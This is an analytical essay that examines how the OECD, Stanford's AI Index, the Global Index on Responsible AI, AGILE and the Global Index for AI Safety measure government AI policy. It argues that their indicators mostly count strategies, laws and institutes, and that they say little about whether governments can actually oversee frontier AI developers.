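Two inputs to the index come from the survey behind the Digital Government Index, according to the OECD's *Digital Government Index and Open, Useful and Re-usable Data Index* (2026). The first is whether a government has a strategic approach to cloud infrastructure, and the second is whether the central government uses AI in its internal processes, public services and policymaking. Both concern the state as a user of technology, and a government scores higher on the second by using AI more widely.

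Germany and the United States didn't take part in that survey in 2025, so the OECD has to estimate these two inputs for them or find the facts elsewhere. This may not affect their totals much, because the two inputs together would make up about 7% of the index if all 28 indicators had equal weight. Any single indicator of oversight would also have a limited effect. If the OECD added a twenty-ninth indicator for the power to delay a model's release, with equal weight, a country that gained this power would rise by about 3.4 points out of 100.

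The index is modular, so the OECD can add new measures as it develops them, according to Ukraine's National Repository of Academic Texts, *ОЕСР* (2026), which summarizes the technical paper. The paper presents results for 2023 and 2024, checks their robustness and sensitivity, and finds wide differences both between countries and between components. Because a high score on one component can offset a low score on another, the total can hide large differences between components. A reader interested in regulation would do better to start with the component results and country profiles on the OECD's website.

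#### The limits that the OECD sets

The OECD says it doesn't intend the index as a country ranking, an absolute measure of implementation, a measure of overall AI readiness or digital maturity, or a guide to which policies a country should adopt. It updates the index every year and advises care in comparing results across years, because the indicators and data may change.

These sensible limits rule out some of the most tempting uses. A minister who cites the index as proof that a country is "ready for AI" is making a claim the OECD has disowned. The warning against ranking will be harder to enforce, because the OECD offers a composite index for systematic comparisons between countries and anyone with the scores can sort them.

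The index is also limited to OECD members, though the organisation hopes to add other countries that have adopted its AI recommendation, and members of the Global Partnership on AI, when comparable data exist. For now, it can't be used to compare members with China, where DeepSeek and other developers of advanced models are based, or with Singapore and Kenya, which belong to the international network of AI safety institutes.

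The OECD's *AI Index*, an early project page, described a more ambitious index. It said that policymakers needed a framework to assess AI policies and practices for trustworthiness, benefit to people and innovation. The index was also meant to inform the 2024 review of the principles. The finished index came out 21 months after governments had updated the principles, and its stated purpose is now to monitor implementation. That aim is narrower because a government can implement a recommendation faithfully and still get poor results.

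The OECD worked hard to secure agreement on the method. An expert group met eight times over two years, and the OECD presented the methodology and results five times to its working party on AI governance, where member governments have delegates. Governments are more likely to accept a measure they helped to shape, but they have little reason to ask for an indicator on which they would do badly. This is a general risk when the subjects of an index help to design it, and it may not explain what this index contains.

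### The AI component of the Digital Government Index

The Digital Government Index assesses whether central governments have the foundations for digital public services, such as shared data systems, digital identity and trained staff. It uses 155 data points per country and produces a score between 0 and 1. The OECD average rose from 0.61 in 2023 to 0.70 in 2025.

The OECD's AI maturity component scores answers to survey questions about a government's preparations to use AI. The questions cover strategies for AI in government and how openly officials drew them up, guardrails such as oversight and ethical advisory bodies, transparency about algorithms, and how widely the government uses AI. They all concern the state's own use of AI, not its power over AI developers.

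The OECD bases its AI indicators on answers from senior officials whom each government chose. It collected the answers in the first half of 2025 and asked about policies in place from January 2023 to December 2024. OECD staff checked the answers against supporting evidence, looked for contradictions between sections and went back to the officials with questions. Each country then approved its own data. Officials know about internal arrangements that no outsider could find, but they also have an interest in a good result. The checks are better at catching false claims than at identifying arrangements that exist but achieve little.

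#### What "oversight" means in the survey

The Outlook uses "oversight" in two senses, and both differ from the oversight that frontier models need. An oversight body monitors the government's use of AI. The Outlook also treats "oversight and accountability" as an area of government in which officials can use AI as a tool, as they do in 12 of 36 OECD countries.

The Outlook's example of the second meaning is Alice, a Brazilian system that looks for signs of fraud and error in public purchasing. In 2023 it analysed nearly 191,000 acquisitions and triggered 203 audits, on contracts worth the equivalent of €4.15 billion. Readiness indices seldom record concrete results like these. But Alice uses AI to help oversee suppliers and officials, and a country could do that very well without having anyone who could examine the model behind such a system.

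Most governments rely on outside developers for at least part of their AI. The Outlook mentions Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and Mistral's Le Chat, and models such as Meta's Llama that governments run on their own machines. Some governments restrict particular systems, such as DeepSeek's, in their own offices. This protects their data, but the developer can still train the model and sell it to everyone else.

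#### Frameworks and operation

The Outlook gives counts for many government arrangements. It also draws on a separate survey annex that the OECD didn't score, so some items in this table may not affect a country's result.

| Arrangement for AI in government | OECD countries, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| At least one guardrail of any kind | 36 |
| A strategy for AI in government | 33 |
| Training programmes | 32 |
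| At least one institution responsible for governing AI in the public sector | 30 |
| Central support for buying AI | 21 |
| Compulsory risk assessment before deployment | 14 |
| Internal review committees | 12 |
| Audits after deployment | 11 |
| A formal standard for transparency | 11 |
| Any measurement of the impact of AI uses | 10 |
| A way for citizens to give feedback or complain | 8 |
| An open register of algorithms | 6 |

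Far fewer countries have specific controls than general arrangements. All 36 have a guardrail, but fewer than a third audit their systems after deployment. The OECD adds that the bodies responsible for AI in government focus more on guidance than enforcement. A yes-or-no indicator for having a guardrail would give every country the same mark despite these differences.

Even the more demanding items are mostly rules-based. Fourteen governments require a risk assessment before they deploy a system. An outcome-based indicator would record how many assessments these governments carried out and how often one led officials to change or abandon a project.

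The OECD finds the same weakness across the whole Digital Government Index. In its view, progress is real but "remains concentrated in strategies, frameworks and enabling conditions". It supports this with average scores for four stages of policy:

| Stage | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic approach | 0.77 | 0.87 | +0.10 |
| Policy levers, such as mandates and legal frameworks | 0.64 | 0.80 | +0.16 |
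| Implementation | 0.59 | 0.78 | +0.19 |
| Monitoring | 0.45 | 0.65 | +0.20 |

These averages support only part of the claim. Governments do score best on strategy and worst on monitoring, but implementation and monitoring rose the most between 2023 and 2025. The gap between strategy and implementation halved, from 0.18 to 0.09. It may have narrowed partly because strategy scores were already high, with less room to rise, and partly because the 2025 averages include three countries that had no data in 2023. The OECD also reports that monitoring scores didn't improve in some areas. In Proactiveness, the dimension that covers the use of AI across government, the monitoring score stayed at 0.53. For AI in particular, the counts of specific controls are better evidence for the OECD's diagnosis than the averages are.

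#### What can raise an AI maturity score

Governments can raise their AI maturity score by using more AI as well as by controlling it better. Belgium, Israel, Latvia, Norway and Portugal made significant progress after 2023, which the OECD attributes largely to new strategies, wider use of AI and more open consultation. It doesn't list guardrails among the main reasons. Someone who sees only the higher scores could easily mistake them for evidence of better supervision, even of the governments' own systems.

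The OECD expects EU members' scores to rise as the EU's AI Act takes effect. Many provisions that matter to the index, such as those on algorithmic transparency, didn't yet apply in 2023 and 2024, and most member states hadn't implemented the Act's obligations. The index therefore gave them less credit for law that wasn't yet in force than Oxford Insights appears to have given.

One of the Outlook's examples, Spain's Agency for the Supervision of AI, does have authority over companies. It is responsible for the ethical and safe use of AI by both public and private bodies. The Outlook includes it because it helps to govern AI in the public sector, for example by drafting guidelines for public services, and includes Czechia's advisory committee for the same reason. An indicator of whether such an institution exists would count the two in the same way and leave out the Spanish agency's role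 in the private sector.

The absence of Germany and the United States matters more for frontier AI than for digital government in general. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all American, so the AI maturity component has no 2025 result for the government with the most direct authority over them. According to the OECD, France has every item that the component measures, but this is not evidence that the French government could examine the next model from Mistral, a French developer of advanced models, before its release.

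## What Stanford's AI Index counts about governments

Unlike the OECD, Stanford's AI Index team has no member governments to question, so it mostly counts what governments do in public: the strategies they publish, the laws they pass and the contracts they sign. The annual AI Index report presents such counts, including the number of AI laws a country has passed, without scoring countries overall or judging whether more laws are better. The team's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, an interactive website, ranks countries and always gives more points for more AI laws.

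Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) published its latest report, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, in April 2026. Most of the report's material on governments is in two of its nine chapters, chapter 8 on policy and chapter 3 on responsible AI.

### The series in the policy chapter

Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), the eighth chapter, combines data that the AI Index team collects itself with data from other organisations. These are the main series on what governments do:

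| Series | Source of the data | What adds to the count | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI strategies | Oxford Insights, with additions by the AI Index team | A published strategy | A world map; emerging economies adopted more than half of the new strategies in 2024 |
| National AI laws | Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital policy | An AI-related law that a G20 country has enacted | 11 in 2025; since 2016, 25 in the United States and 17 in South Korea |
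| US state AI laws | The AI Index team's searches of 50 legislatures' websites | An enacted bill whose final text includes "artificial intelligence" | 150 in 2025; 62 in California since 2016 |
| US federal AI regulations | The AI Index team | A federal rule or executive order on AI | 58 in 2025 |
| Witnesses on AI in the US Congress | The AI Index team | A person who testifies at a hearing on AI | 102 in 2025 |
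| Public spending on AI | Government contract and grant records | An AI-related contract, or in the United States also a grant | About $20.4 billion in the United States and $3.7 billion in Europe, 2013–24 |
| State-backed AI supercomputers | Epoch AI, a research organisation | A public or public-private computing cluster | China 85, Europe and Central Asia 44, North America 41 |

Stanford HAI advises readers to treat its strategy data as "policy intent rather than actual progress", because the data cover what governments have published. Oxford Insights supplies much of the data, so they aren't independent of its readiness ranking. Stanford HAI says the next challenge is to implement the strategies and strengthen regulatory capacity, particularly in Africa, but the chapter has no data series for either.

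### What makes a law "AI-related"

*Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026), an Our World in Data page that republishes the series, explains how national laws are counted. Software searches legislative websites for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", then analyses the legal texts, and people check the results. Each law counts once, however many AI provisions it contains, and bills still under debate don't count.

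The previous edition of the AI Index used a different rule. It counted a law if the title or text included "artificial intelligence" in the local language, and it searched 116 countries and territories, according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2024* (2025). Under an earlier method, Fattorini and colleagues reported 23 American laws from 2017 to 2023. The new total for 2016 to 2025 is 25. Congress may have passed more than two AI laws in 2024 and 2025, since the change of method could have removed some older laws from the count.

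The series on US states has the simplest rule, which two laws from 2025 illustrate. In April, Montana enacted the Right to Compute Act, which protects people's right to own and use computing resources for lawful purposes. The state may restrict that right only where doing so is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. In September, California enacted SB 53, which requires developers of large AI models to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents, and protects whistleblowers. Both texts contain the phrase "artificial intelligence".

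| | Montana's Right to Compute Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect | Limits what the government may restrict | Limits what large developers may keep to themselves |
| Helps a government obtain information from frontier developers | No | Yes |
| Adds to the total for all states in 2025 | 1 of 150 | 1 of 150 |
| Adds to the state's own total since 2016 | 1 of 8 | 1 of 62 |

If California had passed its own right-to-compute law instead of SB 53, every number in the chapter would be the same.

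Sorting laws by their effect would make the count better, but it takes judgement. Montana's law, for example, protects some users of AI but also restrains others, because it requires anyone who lets AI control critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy that allows a human to take over. A plain count avoids such decisions, and other researchers can reproduce it. Stanford HAI warns that the number of laws does not measure their significance.

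The count also includes laws before they can be enforced. Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination has counted since the governor signed it in May 2024, although in 2025 the legislature postponed its main compliance dates to the middle of 2026. Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act still counts as one law, even though the state removed most of the duties on private companies before passing it.

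National totals have the same problem. Japan's ten laws include a 2025 act that promotes AI research and use and creates a strategy headquarters under the prime minister. The American total includes the Take It Down Act, which requires websites to remove intimate images shared without the consent of the person shown, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a report. The law has penalties, but it doesn't give anyone the power to inspect a frontier model.

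Some binding rules seem to be missing. China has only one law in the series, although the chapter's timeline of the year's events includes mandatory rules on labelling AI-generated content that Chinese regulators issued in March 2025. Those rules probably don't count because they came from regulators rather than the legislature. The chart also has no entry for the European Union, whose AI Act began to impose duties on providers of general-purpose models in August 2025, including risk assessments for the models that pose the greatest risks. No other measure in the timeline is closer to frontier oversight, but the Act doesn't appear to add to the totals for France or Germany.

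The count of US federal AI regulations can rise when the government gives up powers. In January 2025, the Trump administration revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had included reporting requirements for advanced models. It then issued an order called "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which Stanford HAI lists among the AI-related regulations of 2025. The list also includes an export control rule from January 2025 that the administration rescinded in May. The total of 58 regulations in 2025, up from one in 2016, therefore doesn't show that the government had more control over developers at the end of the year than at the start.

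### From mentions of AI to witnesses

Earlier editions of the report also counted how often legislators mentioned AI. The contents list of Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2025) includes a section on "Global AI Mentions". The 2026 chapter drops this series, and its closest equivalent, a count of witnesses at hearings on AI, covers only the US Congress. The number of witnesses rose from 5 in 2017 to 18 in 2022 and 131 in 2023, and was 102 in 2025.

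Hearings are one way for a government to obtain information, because members of Congress can question developers in public. But the series counts witnesses, so an executive who answers questions about a failed safety test adds as much to the total as an economist who discusses jobs.

The mix of witnesses is more informative. Between the Congress that began in 2017 and the one that began in 2025, industry's share of witnesses grew from 13% to 37%, while government's fell from 35% to 10%. Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group, although its chart shows 38% for "other", which includes civil society and nonprofit organisations. A legislature that hears from many companies and few officials may depend on developers for its understanding of frontier models, or it may be doing what oversight requires by making companies explain themselves. Determining which would require reading the transcripts.

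### Public spending

For the United States, the AI Index team adds up grants ($15.9 billion from 2013 to 2024), contracts ($3.9 billion) and a flexible type of agreement that agencies often use for research and prototypes ($0.65 billion). For Europe, it has data only on contracts, and many of those records show the most a government could spend rather than what it spent. Stanford HAI therefore presents the two regions separately. The United Kingdom accounts for $1.6 billion of the European total, Germany for $505 million and France for $320 million.

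The Department of Defense accounted for 74% of American contracts and flexible agreements by value in 2024. Most grant money comes from the health department and the National Science Foundation. The chapter doesn't list spending on testing or supervising AI separately, and its method would leave out much of that spending because public employees' salaries are neither contracts nor grants. If a government ended a $2 million contract for model testing and spent the same amount on hiring ten evaluators, its recorded AI spending would fall by $2 million.

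Stanford HAI compares the American total with private investment, which was $285.9 billion in 2025 alone, about fourteen times what the government spent in twelve years. The comparison gives a fair idea of how much richer the industry is than the public bodies that deal with it, but it is a poor guide to whether those bodies have enough money, since testing a model costs far less than developing one.

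### AI sovereignty

The 2026 chapter has a new section on AI sovereignty, which Stanford HAI defines as a state's capacity to make independent decisions about how AI is developed, deployed and governed within its jurisdiction. The section divides sovereignty into infrastructure, data, models, applications and talent. None of these five parts measures governance, although the definition includes it.

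The infrastructure series counts state-backed supercomputers. Europe and Central Asia went from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025, largely through a joint European programme, while South Asia had 2. These machines could help with oversight, because evaluators need a lot of computing power to test large models, but the count doesn't show whether any evaluator has access to them.

For data, the index counts rules that keep data inside a country or restrict its transfer abroad. East Asia and the Pacific had 77 by 2024 and North America had 3. These rules give a state some control over its citizens' data but don't help it examine a model.

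The model series counts public releases. By 2025 the United States had 1,618, China 849, the United Kingdom 229 and France 141. Location matters for oversight because a government can usually compel a company on its own territory more easily than one abroad. But the number of releases is better evidence of how much there is to oversee than of whether anyone oversees it.

The last two parts cover AI investment by field of application and the movement of leading researchers between countries. When researchers move to a country, its government could find it easier to hire testers, or the researchers could all join companies that pay several times as much.

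### Safety institutes and enforcement

The policy chapter has no series on regulators' staff or budgets, on models that governments have tested, or on penalties that they have imposed. The material closest to frontier oversight is in Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), the report's third chapter, which includes a short section and a map on AI safety institutes:

- Fully operational: the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Israel.
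- Launched: India and France.
- In development: Canada, South Korea, Germany and Brazil.
- Members of the international network without an institute of their own: Kenya and Australia.

The list comes from All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit, and dates from 2025. Some of it is out of date. For example, the chapter still calls the American institute "USAISI", although the government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

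The map shows whether an institute exists and how far along it is, but not how many people work there, which models they have tested or what happened afterwards. The British and Israeli institutes get the same colour. Stanford HAI does note in the text that the EU AI Office differs in an important way, because it combines evaluation with enforcement powers under the AI Act. No indicator in the chapter measures this link between testing and the authority to act on the results.

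Another map in the chapter covers international agreements. Only Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan endorsed every major initiative on AI governance from 2019 to 2025. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the declaration of the 2025 Paris summit, so they do worse on this measure than Italy, which doesn't appear in the chapter's list of safety institutes. Ranking these three countries by signatures, a rules-based indicator, gives the opposite order from ranking them by whether they have an operational institute.

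The chapter discusses enforcement in its section on privacy, using scores from the Global Index on Responsible AI. The index examines whether a country's data protection laws have regulators with the power to enforce them. The scores come from a survey from late 2023 and early 2024. They concern personal data, and a privacy regulator's powers would apply to a frontier developer only where it handles such data.

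The chapter also reports safety tests of models, but these are not government tests. Stanford researchers maintain one of these, HELM Safety, on which most of the models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1. The scores are evidence about the models and do not show whether any government has a testing body.

### The gap between capability and preparedness

In the introduction to the 2026 report, Stanford HAI describes a gap "between what AI can do and how prepared we are to manage it", which it says appears in every chapter. In its view, governance frameworks and evaluation methods are struggling to keep pace with the technology. It also concludes that the infrastructure for responsible AI is growing unevenly and more slowly than the use of AI.

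The AI Incident Database, to which anyone can submit cases, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose about their models, fell from 58 to 40 out of 100. Almost all leading developers publish results from tests of ability, but few publish results from tests of safety and fairness.

These figures all describe AI systems and the companies that make them. More incidents might mean that governments are failing to prevent harm, or that more people use AI and more journalists write about it. Human editors review the submitted cases, which often come from news reports, so the total doesn't show whether any public agency noticed an incident first. Falling transparency makes a legal power to demand information more valuable, but it doesn't show which governments have that power.

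The report has test scores for AI systems but almost no measurements of governments. The claim that governments are falling behind is probably right, but the report's data can't show how far behind any particular government is. Stanford HAI acknowledges the general problem, writing that what nobody can yet measure matters as much as what people can.

### The policy pillar of the Vibrancy Tool

The Vibrancy Tool turns some of the same counts into a ranking. The version that Fattorini and colleagues described in 2024 had 42 indicators in eight pillars, with three indicators in the "Policy and Governance" pillar. The points in the last column are each indicator's weight multiplied by the pillar's weight.

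| Indicator | What it records | Weight within the pillar | Most it can add to the total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI strategy presence | Yes or no | 38.46% | 4.4 points |
| AI legislation passed | Number of AI-related bills enacted | 38.46% | 4.4 points |
| AI mentions in legislative proceedings | Number of times legislators mention AI | 23.08% | 2.6 points |

The policy pillar is worth 11.43% of the total by default, compared with 28.57% for research and development and 22.86% for the economy. Four senior members of the AI Index team each proposed weights, and the tool uses the median. They kept the policy pillar's weight down partly because they lacked data they wanted, such as governments' AI budgets. A user who cares about oversight can raise the pillar's weight with a slider, but this only makes strategies, laws and mentions count for more.

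The tool scales indicators by the min-max method, using totals for one calendar year. Suppose the most active legislature passes five AI laws in a year and the least active passes none. Each law then adds 20 points to the indicator and about 0.9 points to the country's total score. A national right-to-compute law would add as much as a national version of SB 53. In the 2023 ranking, 0.9 points was more than the gap between Japan in ninth place (18.47) and Singapore in tenth (18.15).

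Legislative mentions of AI measure oversight even less directly. The United Kingdom had the most in 2023, the year it hosted the first international summit on AI safety and announced its safety institute. Fattorini and colleagues refer to the summit and the institute when they discuss the country's third-place ranking. Neither is an indicator in the index, though the parliamentary debates they prompted may have raised the number of mentions.

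The tool also has a sub-index for "Policy, Governance, and Public Engagement", which adds three social media indicators to the three in the policy pillar. With the default pillar weights, social media makes up a third of the result. The United States came first for 2023 with 63.14, while the United Kingdom scored 60.21 and Belgium 55.92. Saudi Arabia was in the top ten with 39.73, although it has no laws in the 2026 report's chart of AI legislation. Its score must have come mostly from other things, such as a strategy or a lively online discussion of AI.

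All six indicators in the "Responsible AI" pillar, which makes up 5.71% of the total, count research papers on responsible AI at academic conferences, and none measures government oversight. In the 2026 report's version of these data, accepted papers from China rose from 322 in 2024 to 812 in 2025, while those from the United States fell from 788 to 394. Changes that large would shift both countries' pillar scores a great deal even if neither government had done anything.

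*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025), the latest release, appeared on 24 November 2025. It extends the data through 2024 and has a "streamlined" set of indicators. The pillars also changed, judging by AI Spectrum India's *India ranks third in Global AI Vibrancy Index*, which lists seven, still including policy and governance but with "talent" in place of education and diversity. The United States ranks first and China second, as Al Majalla's *The global AI race heats up* also reports. India rose from fourth to third between the two releases while its score fell from 25.54 to 21.59, so scores from different releases are not comparable.

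Stanford HAI plans another update by the end of 2026. The policy pillar may have to change again because the 2026 report no longer has a series on legislative mentions and now counts national laws only for the G20. Of the tool's 36 countries, 19 are outside the G20, including Singapore and Israel, which Stanford HAI lists as both having an operational safety institute.

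## Other indices that score AI regulation, governance or safety

Stanford's counts can show that a legislature passed an AI law, but not that anyone has applied it. The Global Index on Responsible AI partly addresses this, because its researchers look for evidence that governments have put their rules into practice, but it focuses on human rights rather than frontier models. The Global Index for AI Safety deals more directly with advanced AI, but it credits countries for having a safety institute without measuring what the institute has done.

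### The Global Index on Responsible AI

This index measures countries' commitments, capacities and progress on AI that respects human rights. Its second edition came out in Cape Town on 8 July 2026, as Financial Nigeria reported. It covers 135 countries and the period from November 2023 to September 2025. The publisher, the Global Center on AI Governance, describes the method and main findings in its press release, *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*.

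The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, hired one local expert in each country to collect evidence. Local experts can find documents and court cases that a researcher abroad would miss, but 135 people may not apply a standard in the same way. The indicators are grouped into three pillars (AI policy, civil society engagement and enabling conditions) and also into five dimensions (AI in public services, ethics and sustainability, inclusion and diversity, labour and skills, and trust and safety). The press release reports more than 68,000 data points, while the Center's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) reports more than 100,000. The two figures may come from different stages of the work, and neither is much of a guide to how good the evidence is for any one country.

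#### Frameworks and implementation

For each topic, the researchers record whether a country has a framework, which can be a law, policy, strategy or set of guidelines. They separately look for evidence that the government has implemented it, such as an institution, oversight mechanism, programme, monitoring system, budget or consultation. A country that published guidelines on children and AI but took no further action would have a framework without implementation.

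The Global Center on AI Governance treats each topic in each country as one case. It found evidence of implementation in only 55% of the cases where a framework was active, and in 45% of those in the Global South. For example, 55 countries have a framework on children's rights in AI, but only 27 show evidence of implementing it. Some governments also act without a framework. On AI literacy, 71 countries have a framework and 106 show some activity, so an index that counted only frameworks would miss what at least 35 governments are doing.

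This improves on counting documents. But "implementation" is a broad category, and a ministry's consultation could count as evidence of it, as could a regulator's fine against a company. The 55% is therefore better read as the share of cases in which a government took some action, which may not have been enforcement. Implementation also varies by topic. In Africa, governments have implemented 66% of their frameworks on labour and skills but only 20% of those on ethics and sustainability, perhaps because a training course is easier to start than a system for holding someone to account.

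#### Non-binding rules

The researchers also record whether a framework is legally binding. In the Global South, 78% of cases are non-binding, compared with 42% in the Global North. Of 215 recent frameworks related to AI, 164 (76%) are non-binding.

Since the first edition in 2024, the average number of topics that a Global South country covers has risen from 2.5 to 4.7, but most of the increase is soft law. A voluntary code can change how companies behave, particularly if they expect a law to follow, but it can't compel a developer to hand over safety test results. Oxford Insights' readiness score tends to hide this distinction because its measures are broad enough to credit both binding and voluntary rules.

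#### Misuse by governments

The Center found credible evidence that governments had misused AI in 35 of the 135 countries. This is one of the few findings in these indices about what governments did rather than what they promised. The true number is probably higher, because misuse is harder to find where journalists and courts are not free to expose it. Only 18% of countries require the government to disclose its own AI systems, which makes it even harder to find out how the other governments use AI.

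The finding is about the state's own use of AI, not its oversight of developers. A country with a documented case of unacceptable-risk AI can still score fairly well overall. The press release mentions such cases in Kenya and Ghana, which score 39.53 and 38.43, both above the global average of about 35.

Norway comes first with 74.66, followed by Italy and Ireland. The Netherlands, which led the first edition (Global Center on AI Governance, 2024), is now fifth. The United States scores 53.34. In Asia, the Kyrgyz Republic (51.64) ranks above South Korea (47.69) and Singapore (45.21), although both of those countries have AI safety institutes. That ranking is reasonable for an index of human rights, but it doesn't show which governments can test advanced models. The Center criticises governments for treating AI safety as a technical problem while neglecting harms to people.

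### The AGILE Index

*AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scores 40 countries on 43 indicators in four pillars: AI development, governance environment, governance instruments and governance effectiveness. The index is based on the principle that a country's level of governance should match its level of AI development.

Four Chinese institutions produce the index: the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment, and the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A national science programme and the Beijing city government fund it. In the 2025 edition, China overtook the United States to rank first. The institutions publish many of their scoring rules, so readers concerned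 about bias can check what produces the result.

#### How AGILE gives credit for a law

The instruments pillar has 13 indicators, most of them yes-or-no items that the researchers answer from public documents. For example, they give 100 points to a country that has published a national AI strategy and 0 to one that hasn't. All 40 countries have a strategy, so the item no longer distinguishes between them.

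For a comprehensive AI law, a country gets 100 points if the law is in effect, 50 if it has published a draft or passed a law that hasn't taken effect, and 0 otherwise. South Korea's parliament passed an AI law in December 2024, but the law was not due to take effect until January 2026, so South Korea gets the same 50 points as a country that has only published a bill.

EU members get all 100 points through the AI Act, which formally took effect in August 2024. The researchers collected their evidence by March 2025, five months before the Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models began to apply, so members had full marks before any regulator could enforce those duties.

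AGILE counts binding executive orders as law. Zeng and colleagues attribute the American fall to second place mainly to the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI, which lowered the country's legislation score. AGILE handles this repeal better than Stanford's count of federal regulations, which rose when the new administration replaced the order. But Zeng and colleagues deducted points because a comprehensive measure was gone, and would have done so even if the order had contained no reporting requirements for advanced models.

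If the United States dropped from 100 to 50 on this item, its total would fall by only about 0.6 points, assuming the makers use plain averages throughout the pillar. That could reverse the order of two countries only if their totals were already close or other scores also changed. The methods appendix still cites the United States as an example of a country scoring 100.

#### What carries the weight

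AGILE is an average of averages. Indicators form 17 dimensions, the dimensions in a pillar count equally, and so do the four pillars. The share of the total that each dimension carries follows from this:

| Dimension | What raises the score | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk exposure | Fewer reported AI incidents | 12.5% |
| Overall governance readiness | Good results in general indices of government, digital services and sustainable development | 12.5% |
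| AI infrastructure | Data centres, supercomputers and digital networks | 8.3% |
| AI social acceptance | A public that likes and trusts AI, and companies willing to adopt it | 5.0% |
| AI governance bodies | A body that the government has set up or designated | 3.6% |
| AI impact assessment | A mechanism that the government has introduced | 3.6% |
| AI legislation | Three kinds of AI-related law | 3.6% |

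Public enthusiasm for AI therefore counts for more than having a body to govern it. To explain the governance-body indicator, Zeng and colleagues cite UNESCO's call for an independent officer or other mechanism to oversee audits and monitoring. But the indicator records only whether a body exists, and "designated" could cover a ministry that recently had AI added to its duties.

The incident measure might penalise good oversight. Zeng and colleagues calculate it from public databases of AI incidents and subtract the result from 100, so a country with more recorded incidents scores lower. If a government made developers report incidents and published the reports, its count could rise even if no more harm had occurred. Zeng and colleagues treat incidents as a sign of how urgently a country needs governance, which is reasonable, but a low score could reflect either a more dangerous environment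 or a regulator that finds and records more incidents.

For quantities such as publications, the makers standardise the data instead of using the min-max method:

$$S_c = 25 \times \frac{x_c - \mu}{\sigma} + 50$$

Here $x_c$ is the country's value, $\mu$ is the average across all countries and $\sigma$ measures how widely their values differ. A country at the average gets 50 points, and the makers limit scores to between 0 and 100. As with min-max scaling, a country's points depend on the other countries' values.

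#### "Effectiveness" and "implementation"

The five dimensions of the fourth pillar, governance effectiveness, are public understanding of AI, social acceptance, inclusivity, openness of data and algorithms, and research on governance. The indicators include the share of young programmers who are women, internet use among older people, and survey answers about whether companies that use AI will protect personal data. People may trust companies because regulation is effective or because they have never heard of a data leak. Despite its name, the pillar has no measure of inspections, penalties or model tests. Richer countries average 43 on this pillar and poorer ones 46, partly because people in poorer countries tend to be more optimistic about AI.

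An index's labels can mislead people who read only the summary. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025), an article giving its author's own views, cites AGILE as evidence that middle-income countries trail richer ones by over 40 percentage points in their capacity to put regulation into practice. AGILE has no indicator of whether AI regulators can do their job. The closest measure is overall governance readiness, which AGILE's makers describe as covering "implementation capabilities in AI governance". But they calculate it from general sources such as the World Bank's governance indicators, the Human Development Index and the United Nations' e-government index. A state that scores well on these may well be better at applying an AI law, but AGILE doesn't test whether it is.

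The same article says that Singapore, the United Kingdom and South Korea do well because they have mechanisms such as regulatory sandboxes. No AGILE indicator covers sandboxes, so sandboxes can't directly explain the scores.

AGILE mentions safety institutes only in an item for attending the first meeting of their international network in 2024. This is one of nine items under participation in international governance. If all nine count equally, attendance adds about 0.2 points to the total score.

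### The Global Index for AI Safety

The team behind AGILE published a separate index of readiness for AI safety in February 2025. *Global Index for AI Safety* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists its producers as the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' ethics centre. Like AGILE, it covers 40 countries. Its 12 dimensions are grouped into six pillars: governance environment, national institutions, governance instruments, research, international participation and existential safety (preparation for AI that might threaten humanity's survival).

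The United States comes first with 76.0, followed by the United Kingdom (74.6), China (72.7) and South Korea (70.3). The eight highest-scoring countries all have a credited safety institution. Argentina, in 13th place, is the only other country that has one.

#### What counts as a safety institute

The institutions pillar has a single dimension, and its name shows how broad it is: "National AI Safety Institutes/Networks/Labs/Consortiums". The makers describe their method as a "Public Information Survey". Their list of credited bodies gives a better idea of the standard:

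| Country | Body that earns the credit | What the makers' list and timeline record |
|---|---|---|
| United States | AI Safety Institute, plus a consortium | The government's announcement of the institute in November 2023 |
| United Kingdom | AI Safety Institute, plus a laboratory for AI security research | The institute's establishment in November 2023 |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | The designation of the centre as the country's safety institute |
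| France | AI evaluation centre | An agreement between two bodies to set up an evaluation programme |
| China | AI Development and Safety Network | The establishment of a network |
| Argentina | Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security | The unit's establishment |

Canada, Japan and South Korea complete the group of nine. To be listed, a country must have announced, designated or set up something the makers regard as a national AI safety institution, but it does not need to have tested a model.

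Argentina's entry shows how little the standard requires. The index's source is an Argentine government notice about new tools to fight cybercrime, which suggests that the credited unit uses AI for police work rather than examining AI. Argentina, Denmark and Peru took part in none of the ten international initiatives in the index, and none of the three has a listed safety law or framework. Argentina still scores 27.9, ahead of Italy, India and Switzerland, while Denmark and Peru, which have no credited institution, score 19.1 and 15.8. The security unit probably accounts for most of the difference.

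The institutions pillar doesn't include staff, budgets, access to models, tests or consequences. If the British institute stopped testing but kept its name and website, nothing in the published method would lower Britain's score on this pillar.

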